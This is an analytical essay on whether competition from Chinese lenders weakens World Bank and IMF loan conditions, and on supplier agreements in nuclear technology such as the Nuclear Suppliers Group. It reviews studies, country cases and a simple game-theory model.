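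Clark and Dolan's interviews cast some doubt on the idea that borrowers haggle over the number of conditions. A senior official who had represented the United States on the boards of both the Bank and the IMF recalled that ambassadors sometimes got in touch about IMF loans, but could not remember any country asking for lighter conditions at the World Bank. Clark and Dolan think Bank staff favour America's friends without being asked, either to please the Bank's largest shareholder or because they share its opinion of the borrowers. Staff might also respond to Chinese competition without being asked. And a borrower with a Chinese offer would probably mention it to the staff designing its loan, not to the American on the board.

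### The conditions that governments resist most

McLean used data on 807 budget-support projects from 2004 to 2017 to test her claim that borrowers most resist politically costly conditions. She put conditions on the rule of law, public administration and public sector management in this category. One such condition required a government to adopt a budget transparency code and submit it to the national assembly.

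She judges whether a borrower could credibly turn to China by how closely it voted with China at the UN and by how many aid projects China had funded there in the previous year. She counts projects instead of dollars because 38 per cent of Chinese projects in the database have no recorded amount.

Each additional Chinese project was associated with about 3 per cent fewer World Bank conditions on public administration, 2 per cent fewer on public sector management and 1 per cent fewer overall. Five additional projects would correspond to about 14 per cent fewer conditions on public administration. The estimate for conditions on the rule of law is too imprecise to be useful, since the average loan had only 0.1 of them.

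In six less sensitive categories, such as the environment and finance, the number of Chinese projects made no visible difference. This matters because McLean's model allows for a change in 2012 but not for other year-to-year changes. The average number of prior actions fell from 12 to 8 over the period she studied, while China was expanding its aid. If a general trend were producing her result, it should have reduced prior actions in the other categories too.

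The results on UN voting are harder to interpret. A borrower that voted one standard deviation further from China received 1.1 more conditions on public administration, a large difference, since loans with any such conditions had 2.1 on average. But voting further from the United States also raised the number of conditions, by nearly as much, and countries that are close to one power tend to be far from the other. By McLean's estimates, a government that shifted its votes away from the United States and equally far towards China would see little change in its number of conditions. The count of Chinese projects is better evidence that having another lender matters.

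### Why the results differ

| Study | Coverage | Measure of Chinese aid | Conditions counted | Link with Chinese aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez | Africa, from 2000 for China | Money | Prior actions and benchmarks | Fewer conditions |
| Maroof | Africa, 2001–2014 | Money | Prior actions | Slightly fewer |
| Maroof | 132 countries, 2001–2014 | Money | Prior actions | None clear |
| Clark and Dolan | Worldwide, 2005–2018 | Money | Prior actions | None clear |
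| McLean | Worldwide, 2004–2017 | Number of projects | Prior actions, by subject | Fewer on public administration and management, slightly fewer overall |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which conditions each study counts. The average loan in McLean's data had 9.9 conditions, of which 1.4 concerned public administration. Cutting those 1.4 by 14 per cent lowers the total by only 0.2, or 2 per cent. That is well within Clark and Dolan's margin of error, so their count of all conditions could easily have missed it.

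The measure of Chinese aid also matters. Many amounts are missing, so dollar totals contain large errors, and random errors of this kind tend to make a real effect look smaller. Counting projects avoids some of that problem. It may also better reflect what the Bank's staff want to know, which is whether China regularly agrees to fund the borrower. A steady run of projects is better evidence of that than one huge loan backed by oil.

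The period could matter because African loans still had 20 or more conditions in the early years of Chinese lending, so the Bank had more to cut. Region could matter if the Bank faces its toughest competition in Africa. That is plausible, but Maroof's model of all regions does not support it.

None of these studies can rule out that something else drives both Chinese aid and the Bank's terms. But they are good enough to reject the headline figure of 15 per cent for each percentage point, and they make a large worldwide fall in the number of conditions unlikely. A small effect is still quite possible. The most interesting result for the erosion argument is the claim that this effect falls mainly on politically costly conditions, but only McLean's study supports it.

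### Concessions that a count misses

The Bank can also compete without changing its conditions. In *Emulate or differentiate?*, Zeitz (2021) examined World Bank and Chinese finance in more than 100 countries. Where China lent more, the Bank put a larger share of its projects into infrastructure-heavy sectors, China's speciality. The same pattern appeared between regions within countries. In terms of the buyer's test, the Bank was making its offer more valuable to the borrower, which could help the Bank keep its conditions.

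But the shift might also reduce the reach of those conditions. Prior actions come mainly with budget support, so if infrastructure projects replace it, less of the Bank's money will depend on policy reforms, even if no loan loses a condition. Zeitz's result is about sectors, not types of loan, so it does not show whether this happened. The Bank's infrastructure projects also have their own social and environmental standards.

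A less visible concession is to rate the borrower's work more generously. *Strategic Evaluations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2025) examines whether the World Bank did this after the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a China-led development bank, opened in January 2016. The AIIB's 57 founding members included 27 World Bank borrowers. In the AIIB's first three years, these borrowers reduced the number of new World Bank infrastructure projects they took on each year by more than 20 per cent, so the World Bank had reason to want them back.

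Qian and colleagues argue that openly relaxing conditions for the founders would have encouraged other borrowers to demand the same. Project ratings attract little attention abroad, but governments can boast of good ones at home, and ratings can influence future lending. Bank staff who supervise a project write the first evaluation, and an independent group within the Bank then reviews it.

Qian and colleagues compared 3,192 of these first evaluations, from 2007 to 2020. After the AIIB opened, founders' ratings rose by 0.11 to 0.12 points on a six-point scale relative to other borrowers', equivalent to raising about one project in nine by one grade. The statistical evidence for this increase is fairly weak. The effect was about 0.2 points in the Bank's lending to poorer countries, where ratings help determine how much cheap finance a country gets, and there was no clear effect elsewhere.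 Countries that joined the AIIB later saw no increase.

Better ratings could mean better projects. If staff had inflated the founders' ratings, independent reviewers would probably have lowered them more often. In desk reviews they did not, which Qian and colleagues take to mean that the reviewers were lenient too. It could equally mean that the ratings were fair. In the more thorough reviews, which include project visits, reviewers were about 37 percentage points less likely to downgrade founders' projects. The difference is large, but it comes from fewer than 350 projects, which the reviewers did not choose at random.

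Qian and colleagues also interviewed three economists who had worked at the Bank. One said competition from lenders such as the AIIB put lending staff under pressure and might lead them to relax some standards. Another thought the AIIB's founding countries were probably less likely to receive bad ratings. The third, who had left for another development bank, knew of no case in which relations with a country had affected a rating.

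## Are conditions enforced when the borrower can go elsewhere?

A prior action is hard to dodge because the borrower has to act before the money arrives. Many other conditions depend on a threat. For example, a lender pays out a loan in instalments and warns that it will stop if the borrower breaks its promises, or a donor warns that next year's aid depends on fair elections. Such a threat works only if the recipient believes it and would suffer from losing the money.

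One way a rival donor can weaken a threat to cut aid is by offering to replace some of it. Suppose a government would lose 12 units of support at home by reforming, and losing its aid would be as bad as losing 40. If it sees an even chance that the donor will stop paying, its expected loss from refusing to reform is 20, so it reforms. If a rival would replace half the aid, the loss falls to 20 and the expected loss to 10, so the government refuses.

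The rival can have the same effect without lending anything. If the donor fears that a client it cuts off will join the other side, the chance that the donor stops paying might drop from a half to a quarter. The expected cost of refusing is then 10 again, a quarter of the full 40 that the government would still lose if payments stopped. If both effects apply, the expected cost is 5.

### Aid and democracy in Africa

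Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argued that Western threats to cut off aid to African dictators were not credible during the Cold War, because the dictators knew that the West risked losing them to the Soviet Union. Goldsmith had found, using data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997, that aid made countries slightly more democratic. Dunning reanalysed the data and estimated the effect separately for the years before and after 1987, by which time the Soviet Union was pulling back from the continent. He found a positive effect only in the later years, and it was small.

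If Western conditions worked because a rival had disappeared, they should have weakened when China emerged as a new one. Li (2017), in *Does Conditionality Still Work?*, found that the link between Western aid and democracy faded after 2000, the year China held its first forum with African governments.

Together, the two results fit the erosion argument well, but they depend heavily on comparing one period with another, and many other things changed at both dates. Around 1990, when African rulers lost a possible Soviet patron, the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe also discredited one-party rule, protesters filled the streets of several African capitals, and a decade of economic crisis had left governments short of money. Donors may also have sent more aid to countries that were already opening up, which would make the aid look more effective than it was. Correcting for this statistically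 requires a factor that affects a country's politics only by changing how much aid it gets, and such factors are hard to find.

*Did aid promote democracy* (2015) offers an explanation of the same years that does not depend on donors threatening to leave. Donors watch technical assistance, such as expert advice and training, more closely than other aid, so a ruler cannot easily turn it into jobs and favours for supporters. On this account, African leaders whose aid was more closely monitored had less to hand out and had to concede political rights to their opponents. However, this explanation assumes that the leaders had few other sources of money for their supporters. A rival lender that did not monitor spending could therefore have kept them in power, whether or not Western donors' threats were credible.

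China began lending large sums to developing countries only in the mid-2000s, several years after the forum. If Western conditions were already losing force in 2001, as Li's break implies, Chinese money can hardly have been the main reason, although governments may have acted on money they expected from China. Western donors also had more to withhold, since their aid to sub-Saharan Africa rose from less than $70 per person in 1997 to more than $115 in 2008. But after the attacks of September 2001, the United States had new security reasons to keep some authoritarian governments friendly, and many of the countries most ready for competitive elections had already held them.

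A donor that needs a military base or help against terrorists may keep paying a government that breaks its conditions, even when no rival is offering money. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, finds that on average aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War. Afterwards, authoritarian governments of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change.

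### Broken promises at the World Bank

Watkins (2022), in *Undermining conditionality?*, examined whether borrowers kept the promises in their World Bank project agreements, which is a more direct measure of enforcement than democracy. Watkins found that they complied less when they received Chinese development assistance. This is the third of the four forms of erosion, in which the contract stays the same but the buyer breaks it. It could occur even if Clark and Dolan are right that Chinese aid has no clear effect on the number of prior actions.

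The link has other possible explanations. A ministry running both Chinese and World Bank projects may have too few engineers and accountants to meet every obligation. A government that is bad at keeping promises may also look for lenders who ask for fewer of them, in which case Chinese money would not be causing the poor compliance. On the other hand, if World Bank staff are more lenient with borrowers who have another lender, as Qian and colleagues suspect, official ratings would hide some of the broken promises.

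The World Bank was already enforcing its conditions poorly before China became a major lender. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It*, examined about 200 structural adjustment programmes, which offered governments loans in return for economic reforms. He found no correlation between whether a government carried out the agreed reforms and the share of the promised money it received. If the Bank had enforced its conditions, governments that reformed should have received a larger share.

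His explanation is that most aid agencies set aside money for a country first and decide later whether to release it. By the time staff learn that a government has broken its promises, they usually have no other use for the money, so withholding it would only leave part of their budget unspent.

Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, reports that many country departments at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, paid out as much as 40 per cent of the year's money in the last two months of the budget cycle. Only 2 per cent of the staff interviewed said that promotions depended on how well people's past projects had performed. These figures come from one agency, not the World Bank, but they show why officials might pay a government that has ignored its conditions even if no rival is competing for it.

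Svensson proposed that borrowers should compete for the lender's money. A donor would promise 300 to a group of three countries, rather than 100 to each, and divide it according to how well each performed. Withholding money from one country would then free it for another. Comparing the three would also help the donor tell bad policy from bad luck, since a drought or a fall in export prices might hit all of them.

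The plan has several weaknesses, some of which Svensson discusses. Borrowers might collude, their income would be harder to predict, and managers at the agency might resist losing their discretion. A rival lender would add another weakness, because a country with a good Chinese offer could drop out of the contest.

Kilby (2009), in *The Political Economy of Conditionality*, gives a different explanation, that the World Bank's most powerful member protects its friends. He studied 97 countries with active adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. Neither the payments on each loan nor the exact conditions were public, so he used the Bank's total payments to each country and treated inflation and changes in the official exchange rate as rough signs of whether the government was complying.

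He counted a country as a friend of the United States if it voted with Washington more often on the UN votes that the State Department called important than on UN votes in general. This separates countries that made concessions to Washington from those that simply agree with it. When inflation rose, the Bank paid out less to countries that were not friends, but inflation made almost no difference to what it paid out to friendly ones.

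This is only indirect evidence about enforcement, because high inflation can follow a war or a bad harvest as well as a broken promise about the budget. And 87 per cent of Kilby's observations were of countries friendly to the United States, so the finding that the Bank was stricter with everyone else depends on the remaining 13 per cent. In the abstract of his published article, Kilby claims only that payments depended less on economic performance in countries aligned with the United States.

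One of Kilby's examples gives the erosion argument some support. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the Bank repeatedly released money to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and Senegal even though both kept breaking their conditions. Kilby quotes the economist Kanbur, who blamed pressure from the United States and France. Zaire was an American ally in the Cold War, so Washington may have been lenient partly because it feared losing the country to Moscow. But Kilby's data continue for 14 years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Svensson's explanation does not depend on there being a rival. Competition is one of several reasons for weak enforcement, and removing it would not by itself make a lender strict.

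### Why Angola could refuse and Congo could not

Angola turned down its established lenders and Congo gave in to them, and the details of the two cases show why.

Angola's civil war ended in 2002 and left its infrastructure in ruins. According to *Bailouts From Beijing* (Sundquist 2021), Angola had recently begun several arrangements with the IMF but repeatedly failed to carry out the required reforms. The Fund enforced its conditions by stopping payment. In 2004 Angola returned for more talks and announced that it expected an agreement in the spring, but none came. It instead negotiated oil-backed loans from China Exim Bank, one of the Chinese state's main overseas lenders, and from several Western commercial banks.

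Angola sold oil to China at the market price, and the proceeds went into an account at China Exim Bank. Chinese companies drew on the account to pay for what they were building in Angola, so the Chinese money never left China. This suited a government that wanted roads and power lines more than cash, and it gave the lender good security. Sundquist counts the loan as a bailout because it let Angola rebuild without an IMF programme, but he points out that the Western banks' involvement means China was not a lender of last resort. Angola could do without the IMF because several lenders, including China, were willing to accept its oil.

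Strict enforcement may even have encouraged Angola to leave. When a lender stops paying one borrower, others are more likely to believe it would do the same to them, but it has nothing left to withhold from the borrower it cut off. That borrower compares new offers, and the IMF's offer to Angola required reforms the country had already failed to carry out. The alternative did not last, however, and Angola agreed a $1.4 billion programme with the IMF in 2009, after oil prices collapsed in 2008.

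Congo's deal with China also exchanged minerals for infrastructure. In 2008 Chinese state companies and Congo's state mining company agreed to develop a copper and cobalt mine through a joint venture called Sicomines. Chinese banks would lend money for roads, railways and hospitals, to be repaid from the mine's profits. Congo was meanwhile asking its existing creditors to cancel most of its foreign debt. The IMF objected that the Congolese state was guaranteeing large new debts on terms too expensive for a country seeking such relief.

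Hernandez puts the reduced deal at $3 billion, but the more usual figure is about $6 billion. Hernandez seems to count only the infrastructure money. The original deal had about $6 billion for infrastructure, in two equal parts, and about $3 billion for the mine. The 2009 revision dropped the second infrastructure part, leaving about $3 billion for infrastructure and about $6 billion in total. The whole deal therefore shrank by about a third, not by the two-thirds that Hernandez's figure would imply. The government also withdrew its guarantee for the mining investment.

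The IMF approved a new programme for Congo in December 2009, and in July 2010 the country qualified for $12.3 billion in debt relief. To get this relief, it had given up about $3 billion in Chinese loans, which it would have had to repay.

Both countries were poor, had recently been at war and owned minerals that China wanted. They differed in what they needed from the established lenders. Angola needed money for construction, which an oil buyer could provide, whereas Congo needed debt relief, which only its existing creditors could give. The timing also helped the creditors, because the relief came at the end of the process and Congo had to comply first, as it would with a prior action.

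The established lenders reduced the debt and the guarantee, but they did not gain control over how Congo spent the remaining loan money. *The Political Economy of Chinese Debt and IMF Conditionality* (Kern and Reinsberg, 2021) quotes a press report that $1.163 billion in Sicomines loans went missing, with no evidence that the money had paid for any infrastructure.

### Why borrowers return to the IMF

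Sundquist tried to measure how often Chinese loans keep countries away from the IMF, which two cases cannot show, across 104 countries between 2000 and 2017. Simply comparing countries that borrowed more and less from China would mislead, because countries in trouble may approach both lenders, and American allies may both avoid China and get better treatment from the IMF. China's total lending rises and falls for reasons inside China, such as its foreign currency reserves and the launch of the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme. Sundquist therefore used China's loans to all other countries to predict how much each country would borrow from China each year, then tested whether the predicted borrowing made a new IMF programme less likely.

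In his fullest model, a Chinese loan worth 1 per cent of a country's economy reduces the chance of a new IMF programme that year by ten percentage points. The six-point figure in his introduction comes from a model that does not control for the current account, a country's balance of trade and income with the rest of the world. Even six points is very large, because only about one in ten yearly observations includes a new programme. But the estimates are imprecise, and the ten-point figure could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 point to almost 20.

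The method also has trouble with anything that affects most countries in the same year, as Sundquist acknowledges. For example, the commodity boom of the 2000s made exporters richer, so they had less need of the IMF in the same years that China's lending was growing. Sundquist controls for each country's previous growth and current account and for American interest rates, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. The result is decent evidence that Chinese loans sometimes replace IMF programmes, but not a reliable measure of how often.

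Sundquist argues that China bails out a government only if that government can repay with something other than cash. The IMF lends to almost any member that has repaid its past loans and agrees to reforms, but it accepts repayment only in hard currency. China can also accept oil, minerals or diplomatic favours. In his data, the apparent effect of Chinese loans is larger for countries that export more than $1.5 billion in natural resources a year. But there are too few new IMF programmes among those countries to be sure the difference is real.

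Zimbabwe shows how easily an outsider could overestimate a borrower's alternatives. It has rich mineral deposits, poor relations with the IMF and close ties with China dating from independence in 1980. But it has exported only about $680 million of resources a year since 2000, too little to secure a large loan. China refused its requests for a bailout in 2014, 2015 and 2020. In 2015, Chinese officials reportedly doubted that Zimbabwe could repay and said that China did not provide general budget support.

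Sri Lanka had few natural resources to offer but did better, probably because of its position in the Indian Ocean. It leased a port to a Chinese company for $1.1 billion, let a Chinese submarine visit another and received a $500 million loan during the pandemic. Sundquist reports that the government at the time strongly preferred this help to an IMF programme. Sri Lanka still defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022, and in 2023 it accepted an IMF programme of about $3 billion.

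Kern and Reinsberg studied why countries that have borrowed from China return to the IMF. Across up to 162 countries between 2000 and 2018, they found that IMF programmes tended to follow defaults on debts to other creditors, but a default on Chinese debt led to a programme only when the country had also suffered a severe economic or political shock.

This is partly because the two kinds of creditor react differently when a country cannot pay. Chinese lenders often postpone repayments or offer new loans, while established creditors have usually insisted on an IMF programme before they will renegotiate a debt. Zambia went to the Fund in late 2020 after it defaulted on bonds held by international investors, not because of its Chinese loans. A government in that position needs the Fund's approval as well as its money, and China can supply only the money.

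Kern and Reinsberg also suggest that governments use the Fund as a scapegoat. They argue that many Chinese loans come with kickbacks for a small elite. When falling commodity prices threaten the projects behind those loans, the government has to find money elsewhere. An IMF programme provides some and lets the government blame the Fund for the cuts, while the elite keeps its arrangements with China. This is possible, but the pattern of defaults doesn't show it, because a government with nothing to hide would also go to the IMF if China would not lend it enough.

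Borrowers who return to the IMF face stricter terms when they have borrowed more from China. In Kern and Reinsberg's data, a one-standard-deviation increase in Chinese loans is associated with 2.58 more IMF conditions. The erosion argument predicts the opposite for a lender afraid of losing business. The reason may be that extra debt makes a borrower riskier, as Hernandez points out, or that the country has run out of alternatives by the time it asks for help. The same loans could have weakened the Fund's position earlier, while the country could still borrow from Beijing, but this count leaves out countries that stayed away from the Fund.

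### "No strings attached"

In 1964 Premier Zhou Enlai declared that China "never attaches any conditions" to aid. By 2000 Premier Zhu Rongji was claiming only that China attached no political strings to its help for Africa. Mattlin and Nojonen (2011) tested such claims in *Conditionality in Chinese bilateral lending*, using official documents, interviews and published cases. They concluded that China does not ask for the reforms that the World Bank demands, such as privatisation, but that its loans carry other conditions.

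Some of China's conditions are political, such as recognising the government in Beijing rather than the one in Taiwan. Others are part of the loan itself, which may require the borrower to hire Chinese companies. Carnegie Endowment's *Conditionality in China's Aid Model* (2012) points out that this makes Chinese aid "tied aid", meaning aid that the recipient must spend on the donor's goods and services. Western donors have often tied their aid too.

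A Chinese lender may also use one deal to put pressure on a borrower over another. In 2009 China cut off funding for energy projects in Indonesia during a dispute over Chinese aircraft that an Indonesian airline had ordered. A borrower may also come to depend on Chinese companies in important industries, which gives China influence that isn't written into any contract. Mattlin and Nojonen call their evidence for these last two kinds of pressure tentative. They also doubt that the Chinese state plans most of this pressure, and think it arises from the business activities of many banks and companies.

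Their main difficulty was that loan contracts were secret. Ten years later, *How China Lends*, by Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, analysed 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and borrowers in 24 developing countries. The loans totalled $36.6 billion, according to the South China Morning Post, and 76 of the 100 contracts were with China Exim Bank. The study compared these with 142 loans to Cameroon from 28 other lenders, because Cameroon was the only developing country that had published all its project loan contracts with non-Chinese creditors.

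The Chinese contracts contained unusually broad secrecy clauses, some of which stopped borrowers from revealing that the loan existed. About three-quarters of the contracts kept the debt out of joint negotiations with other official creditors. Contracts from China Development Bank, another large state lender, let the bank demand repayment if the borrower broke off diplomatic relations with China, a condition that is hard to see as anything but political. Gelpern told Devex (*How does China lend*) that no single clause was a "smoking gun" and that the lender's power came from the clauses in combination.

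Gelpern and colleagues could study only available contracts, often from government registers and parliamentary websites. Their sample therefore probably omits the most secretive borrowers and may make Chinese lending look more open than it is. A comparison based on one African country is also a limited guide to what other lenders do elsewhere. But 100 contracts are enough to show that "no strings attached" is false as a general description of Chinese lending.

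Most of these conditions protect the lender's money or China's diplomatic interests. They do not require the borrower to publish its budget or reform its courts, and a secrecy clause works against openness. A government that objects to outside scrutiny may therefore still prefer the Chinese offer, however strict the rest of the contract is. The buyer's test should also include the burden of the rival's conditions, since they make its offer worth less. For some borrowers, the difference between the two offers will be smaller than the slogan suggests.

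Chinese lenders also use collateral to enforce their terms without relying on threats. *How China Collateralizes* examined 22 years of Chinese state lending to governments and other public borrowers in developing countries. Borrowers had put up collateral for almost half of the lending, nearly $420 billion across 57 countries. The share was 68 per cent at China Development Bank. The borrower's export earnings often pass through a foreign bank account that the lender controls, much as Angola's oil money did.

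A lender with such an account can take the money from it if the borrower misses a payment, without having to decide whether to punish a friendly government or risk losing a client. As long as the exports continue, neither pressure on staff to lend nor a rival's offer weakens this security. But an account of oil money secures only repayment. It would not help a lender that wanted an honest election or a published budget, unless the contract allowed the lender to take the money when the borrower failed to meet those conditions and the lender was willing to do so.

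## Agreements among suppliers of nuclear technology, export credits and armed drones

The World Bank and China never agreed on what to ask of borrowers, so a government that disliked the Bank's conditions could seek a loan from China instead. Governments have tried to agree on common terms for nuclear technology, subsidised export loans and armed drones, with very different results.

### When it pays to keep an agreement

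Each member of any supplier agreement would like to break it while the others keep it. Suppose a supplier earns *a* in every period in which all members insist on the agreed condition. If it waives the condition while the others insist on it, it takes some of their customers and earns *b* for one period. The others then waive the condition too, and everyone earns *c* in each later period, where *b* is larger than *a* and *a* is larger than *c*. Let *w* be the value to the supplier today of earning 1 next period. A government facing an election next month may have a low *w*, while a state company that expects to sell reactors for fifty years may have a high one.

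Keeping the agreement is worth a + wa + w²a and so on, which adds up to a/(1 − w). Undercutting is worth b + wc/(1 − w). The supplier does at least as well by keeping the agreement when

w ≥ (b − a)/(b − c)

If a = 10, b = 16 and c = 4, a member that undercuts gains 6 now and loses 6 in every later period. The formula gives 6/12, so the agreement holds if every member's w is at least 0.5.

This assumes that the others notice at once. If they have only a one-in-three chance of noticing in each period, the cheat goes on earning 16 until they do, and w has to be at least 0.75. (For a chance q, the right-hand side becomes (b − a)/(b − a + q(a − c)).)

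A new supplier outside the agreement can do as much damage. Suppose it takes customers from members who keep the condition, so that a falls from 10 to 7. A member that waives the condition can match the newcomer's offer, so b and c stay the same. The minimum w rises to 9/12, or 0.75 again. If a falls to 4, the minimum is 1, and no agreement can last. If the newcomer instead takes 3 from every member, including those that waive the condition, then a, b and c all fall by 3 and the minimum stays at 0.5. An outsider therefore threatens the agreement only to the extent that it hurts members who keep the condition more than members who waive it.

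The minimum w also depends on how many suppliers are in the agreement. Suppose n suppliers share a market equally, an undercutter captures all of it for one period, and nobody earns anything afterwards. The minimum w is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two suppliers and 0.9 for ten.

Fear has the opposite effect. If waiving the condition also exposes the supplier to a danger that reduces its payoff by 4 in each period, b falls to 12 and c to 0, which lowers the minimum w from 0.5 to about 0.17.

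### How India played its suppliers

Enrichment and reprocessing are the two technologies that matter most for the spread of nuclear weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms that split easily, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have civilian uses but can also make the material for a bomb. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that countries got these technologies most easily when many suppliers were competing to sell and the great powers were too hostile to one another to stop them.

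Her best example is India, which let it be known in the 1950s that it would consider help from any country that attached no political strings. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear programme accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials would not tell the Americans whether they had reached a deal with the Soviet Union, but they later volunteered details of what advantages it could offer. They used the same tactic with American allies. When France signed an agreement with India in 1951, a British official worried that Britain was running "a bad third", and in 1955 Britain handed over the design of India's first research reactor.

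India got good technology at good prices while refusing to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate founded in 1957, inspect the facilities it imported. It agreed to looser arrangements with each supplier instead. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor and a reprocessing plant based partly on American designs.

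Greed explains only part of this. According to Gheorghe, Washington and Moscow each wanted to supply India because each feared that the other would not do enough to keep India from building a bomb. This was a better-intentioned version of the "they will buy it anyway" argument, and it helped India to get the bomb that both powers wanted to deny it.

### The sales of the 1970s

India's test came when several other countries were trying to buy the same equipment. France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. American officials feared that exporters eager for orders would neglect safeguards, the inspections that check that material stays in civilian use.

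In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union brought the main exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany joined reluctantly, under pressure from both superpowers. In January 1976 the group adopted guidelines that required inspections of exported nuclear equipment and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Members could still compete for reactor orders. That made the agreement easier to accept, since reactors were most of the business and could not provide separated plutonium without a reprocessing plant.

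The United States needed help from other suppliers to stop France's sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea. It first offered South Korea a share in a multinational reprocessing centre, but the South Koreans saw this as a chance to play suppliers off against each other, so the United States turned to the sellers. France agreed to withdraw if someone compensated it. Canada threatened to withhold the reactors that South Korea wanted unless it gave up the French plant. The United States also threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade with the country. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

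The agreement gave the exporters a common rule, and the United States did much of the enforcing. It could reward France, and it could punish South Korea because it supplied so much else that South Korea needed. In the simple model, members punish an undercutter by undercutting it in return, but nobody threatened to sell reprocessing plants to France's other customers.

The results elsewhere were more mixed. France cancelled the Pakistani plant in 1978, but Pakistan was already working on enrichment with designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998. West Germany refused to cancel the Brazilian contract, but in 1977 it promised not to sell reprocessing technology to anyone else. Brazil completed only one of the eight reactors, largely because it lacked money.

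Members also kept competing over terms that the guidelines left vague. Romania negotiated with an American company for hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from used fuel. In 1978 it bought them instead from a French company, which offered a much lower price and less intrusive inspections. Romanian scientists used them to extract a little plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe treats Romania as a success for the suppliers' group, since the country never got the industrial plant it would have needed for a weapon. But one member had still undercut another two years after both accepted the guidelines.

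### Did the agreement slow the spread of weapons?

Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. South Africa gave up its weapons during the last of these periods. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975. Gheorghe attributes both trends mainly to the suppliers' group. She expects such groups to work best when there is a single great power, as there was after 1991, and worst when several great powers compete fiercely.

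Ten countries are too few to establish what caused the decline. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, points out that other changes in the same years could explain it just as well, namely the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, and a growing number of related agreements. He also suggests that suppliers learned from experience. In the 1950s the United States did not fully understand which technologies were dangerous to share, and it understood this better after India's test. If he is right, exporters will never be as careless again, even if the great powers fall out.

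The effect of learning is hard to separate from the effect of the agreement, because India's nuclear test prompted both the learning and the creation of the group. The diplomatic records on South Korea are better evidence than the count of countries, since they show a sale that was going ahead until other suppliers intervened. But the United States was also threatening South Korea directly, so even that outcome can't be attributed to the agreement alone.

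Suppliers may also export for reasons that have little to do with winning customers. Kroenig (2009) found in *Exporting the Bomb* that strategic circumstances explained transfers of sensitive nuclear technology better than economic ones did. States tended to help the enemies of their enemies, and they were more cautious when a transfer could reduce their own military influence. This suggests that an agreement among suppliers could fail even if none of them needed more business.

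### Inspecting everything the buyer owns

The 1976 guidelines required inspections only of what a supplier had exported. A buyer could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and keep them out of a plant it had built itself. The remedy was to sell only to countries that allowed inspections at all their nuclear facilities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards.

The United States wrote this condition into law in 1978, but France and West Germany would not follow. The outcome at Tarapur, an American-built power station in India, was close to what the erosion argument predicts. India refused full-scope safeguards, so the United States could no longer supply the fuel. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply it instead. France still required inspections at Tarapur, but not at India's other sites. The American condition remained law, but India, the customer it mattered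 most for, could now get fuel without meeting it.

West Germany adopted the condition in 1990 and France in 1991. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that had relied on foreign equipment. The United States, by then the only superpower, used the discovery to press other exporters for stricter rules, and the whole group adopted the condition in 1992. The condition was poorly suited to the problem found in Iraq, which had already accepted inspections at all its declared facilities and hidden the others. The Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement, addressed the problem more directly by giving IAEA inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites.

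A condition that the United States had imposed at its own expense for 14 years thus became the common rule. The American example may have helped, but the other exporters adopted it only after a shock and under pressure, when reactor orders were already scarce.

Suppliers outside the group could still do harm. Iran and North Korea both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan. Gheorghe sees these cases as exceptions that show how well the group worked, since both countries had to go outside it. The cases do show how few sellers were left, but one outside seller was enough for a country willing to put up with isolation.

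### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

In September 2008 the group let its members trade with India, which had nuclear weapons, had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and allowed inspections at only some of its facilities. The group decides by consensus, and the United States pressed the doubtful members hard.

The United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. Fear of losing sales to a rival can hardly have been the main reason, because the rule stopped nearly every rival from selling too. The United States also argued that American companies would sell reactors to India, but by September 2026 none had, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington advocacy group.

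China has sold reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty. When China joined the group in 2004, it claimed that existing contracts allowed it to finish the work it had begun. It later made the same argument for further reactors, though other members did not think the old contracts covered them, and then built more. No member has punished China for these sales, which Gheorghe says undermine one of the group's main rules. But China agreed to the disputed reactors soon after the exception for India, and Pakistan could reasonably ask why China should be stricter with it than India's supporters were with India.

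Both exceptions went to countries that already had nuclear weapons, so they did not create a new nuclear power. But they showed that a large member could get an exception for a friendly country, either by asking for one or by interpreting an old contract broadly.

### A rival with conditions of its own

Russia is now the leading exporter of nuclear power plants. Miller and Volpe's *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* (2022) argues that this is partly because Russia needed to buy influence after the Cold War more than the United States did, and partly because an authoritarian government could protect its nuclear industry from opposition at home. Moscow could therefore keep financing reactors abroad even if voters opposed nuclear power.

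On this account, Russia did not overtake the United States by asking for fewer safeguards. Some of its terms are quite restrictive. Since 2010 it has offered to build, own and operate plants in other countries, which leaves it in control of the fuel and the waste. Its state company, Rosatom, prefers to sell a reactor with fuel for life. It would lose those fuel sales if the customer made its own fuel, so it has a commercial reason not to sell enrichment technology. An agreement is much easier to keep when breaking it would cost the seller money.

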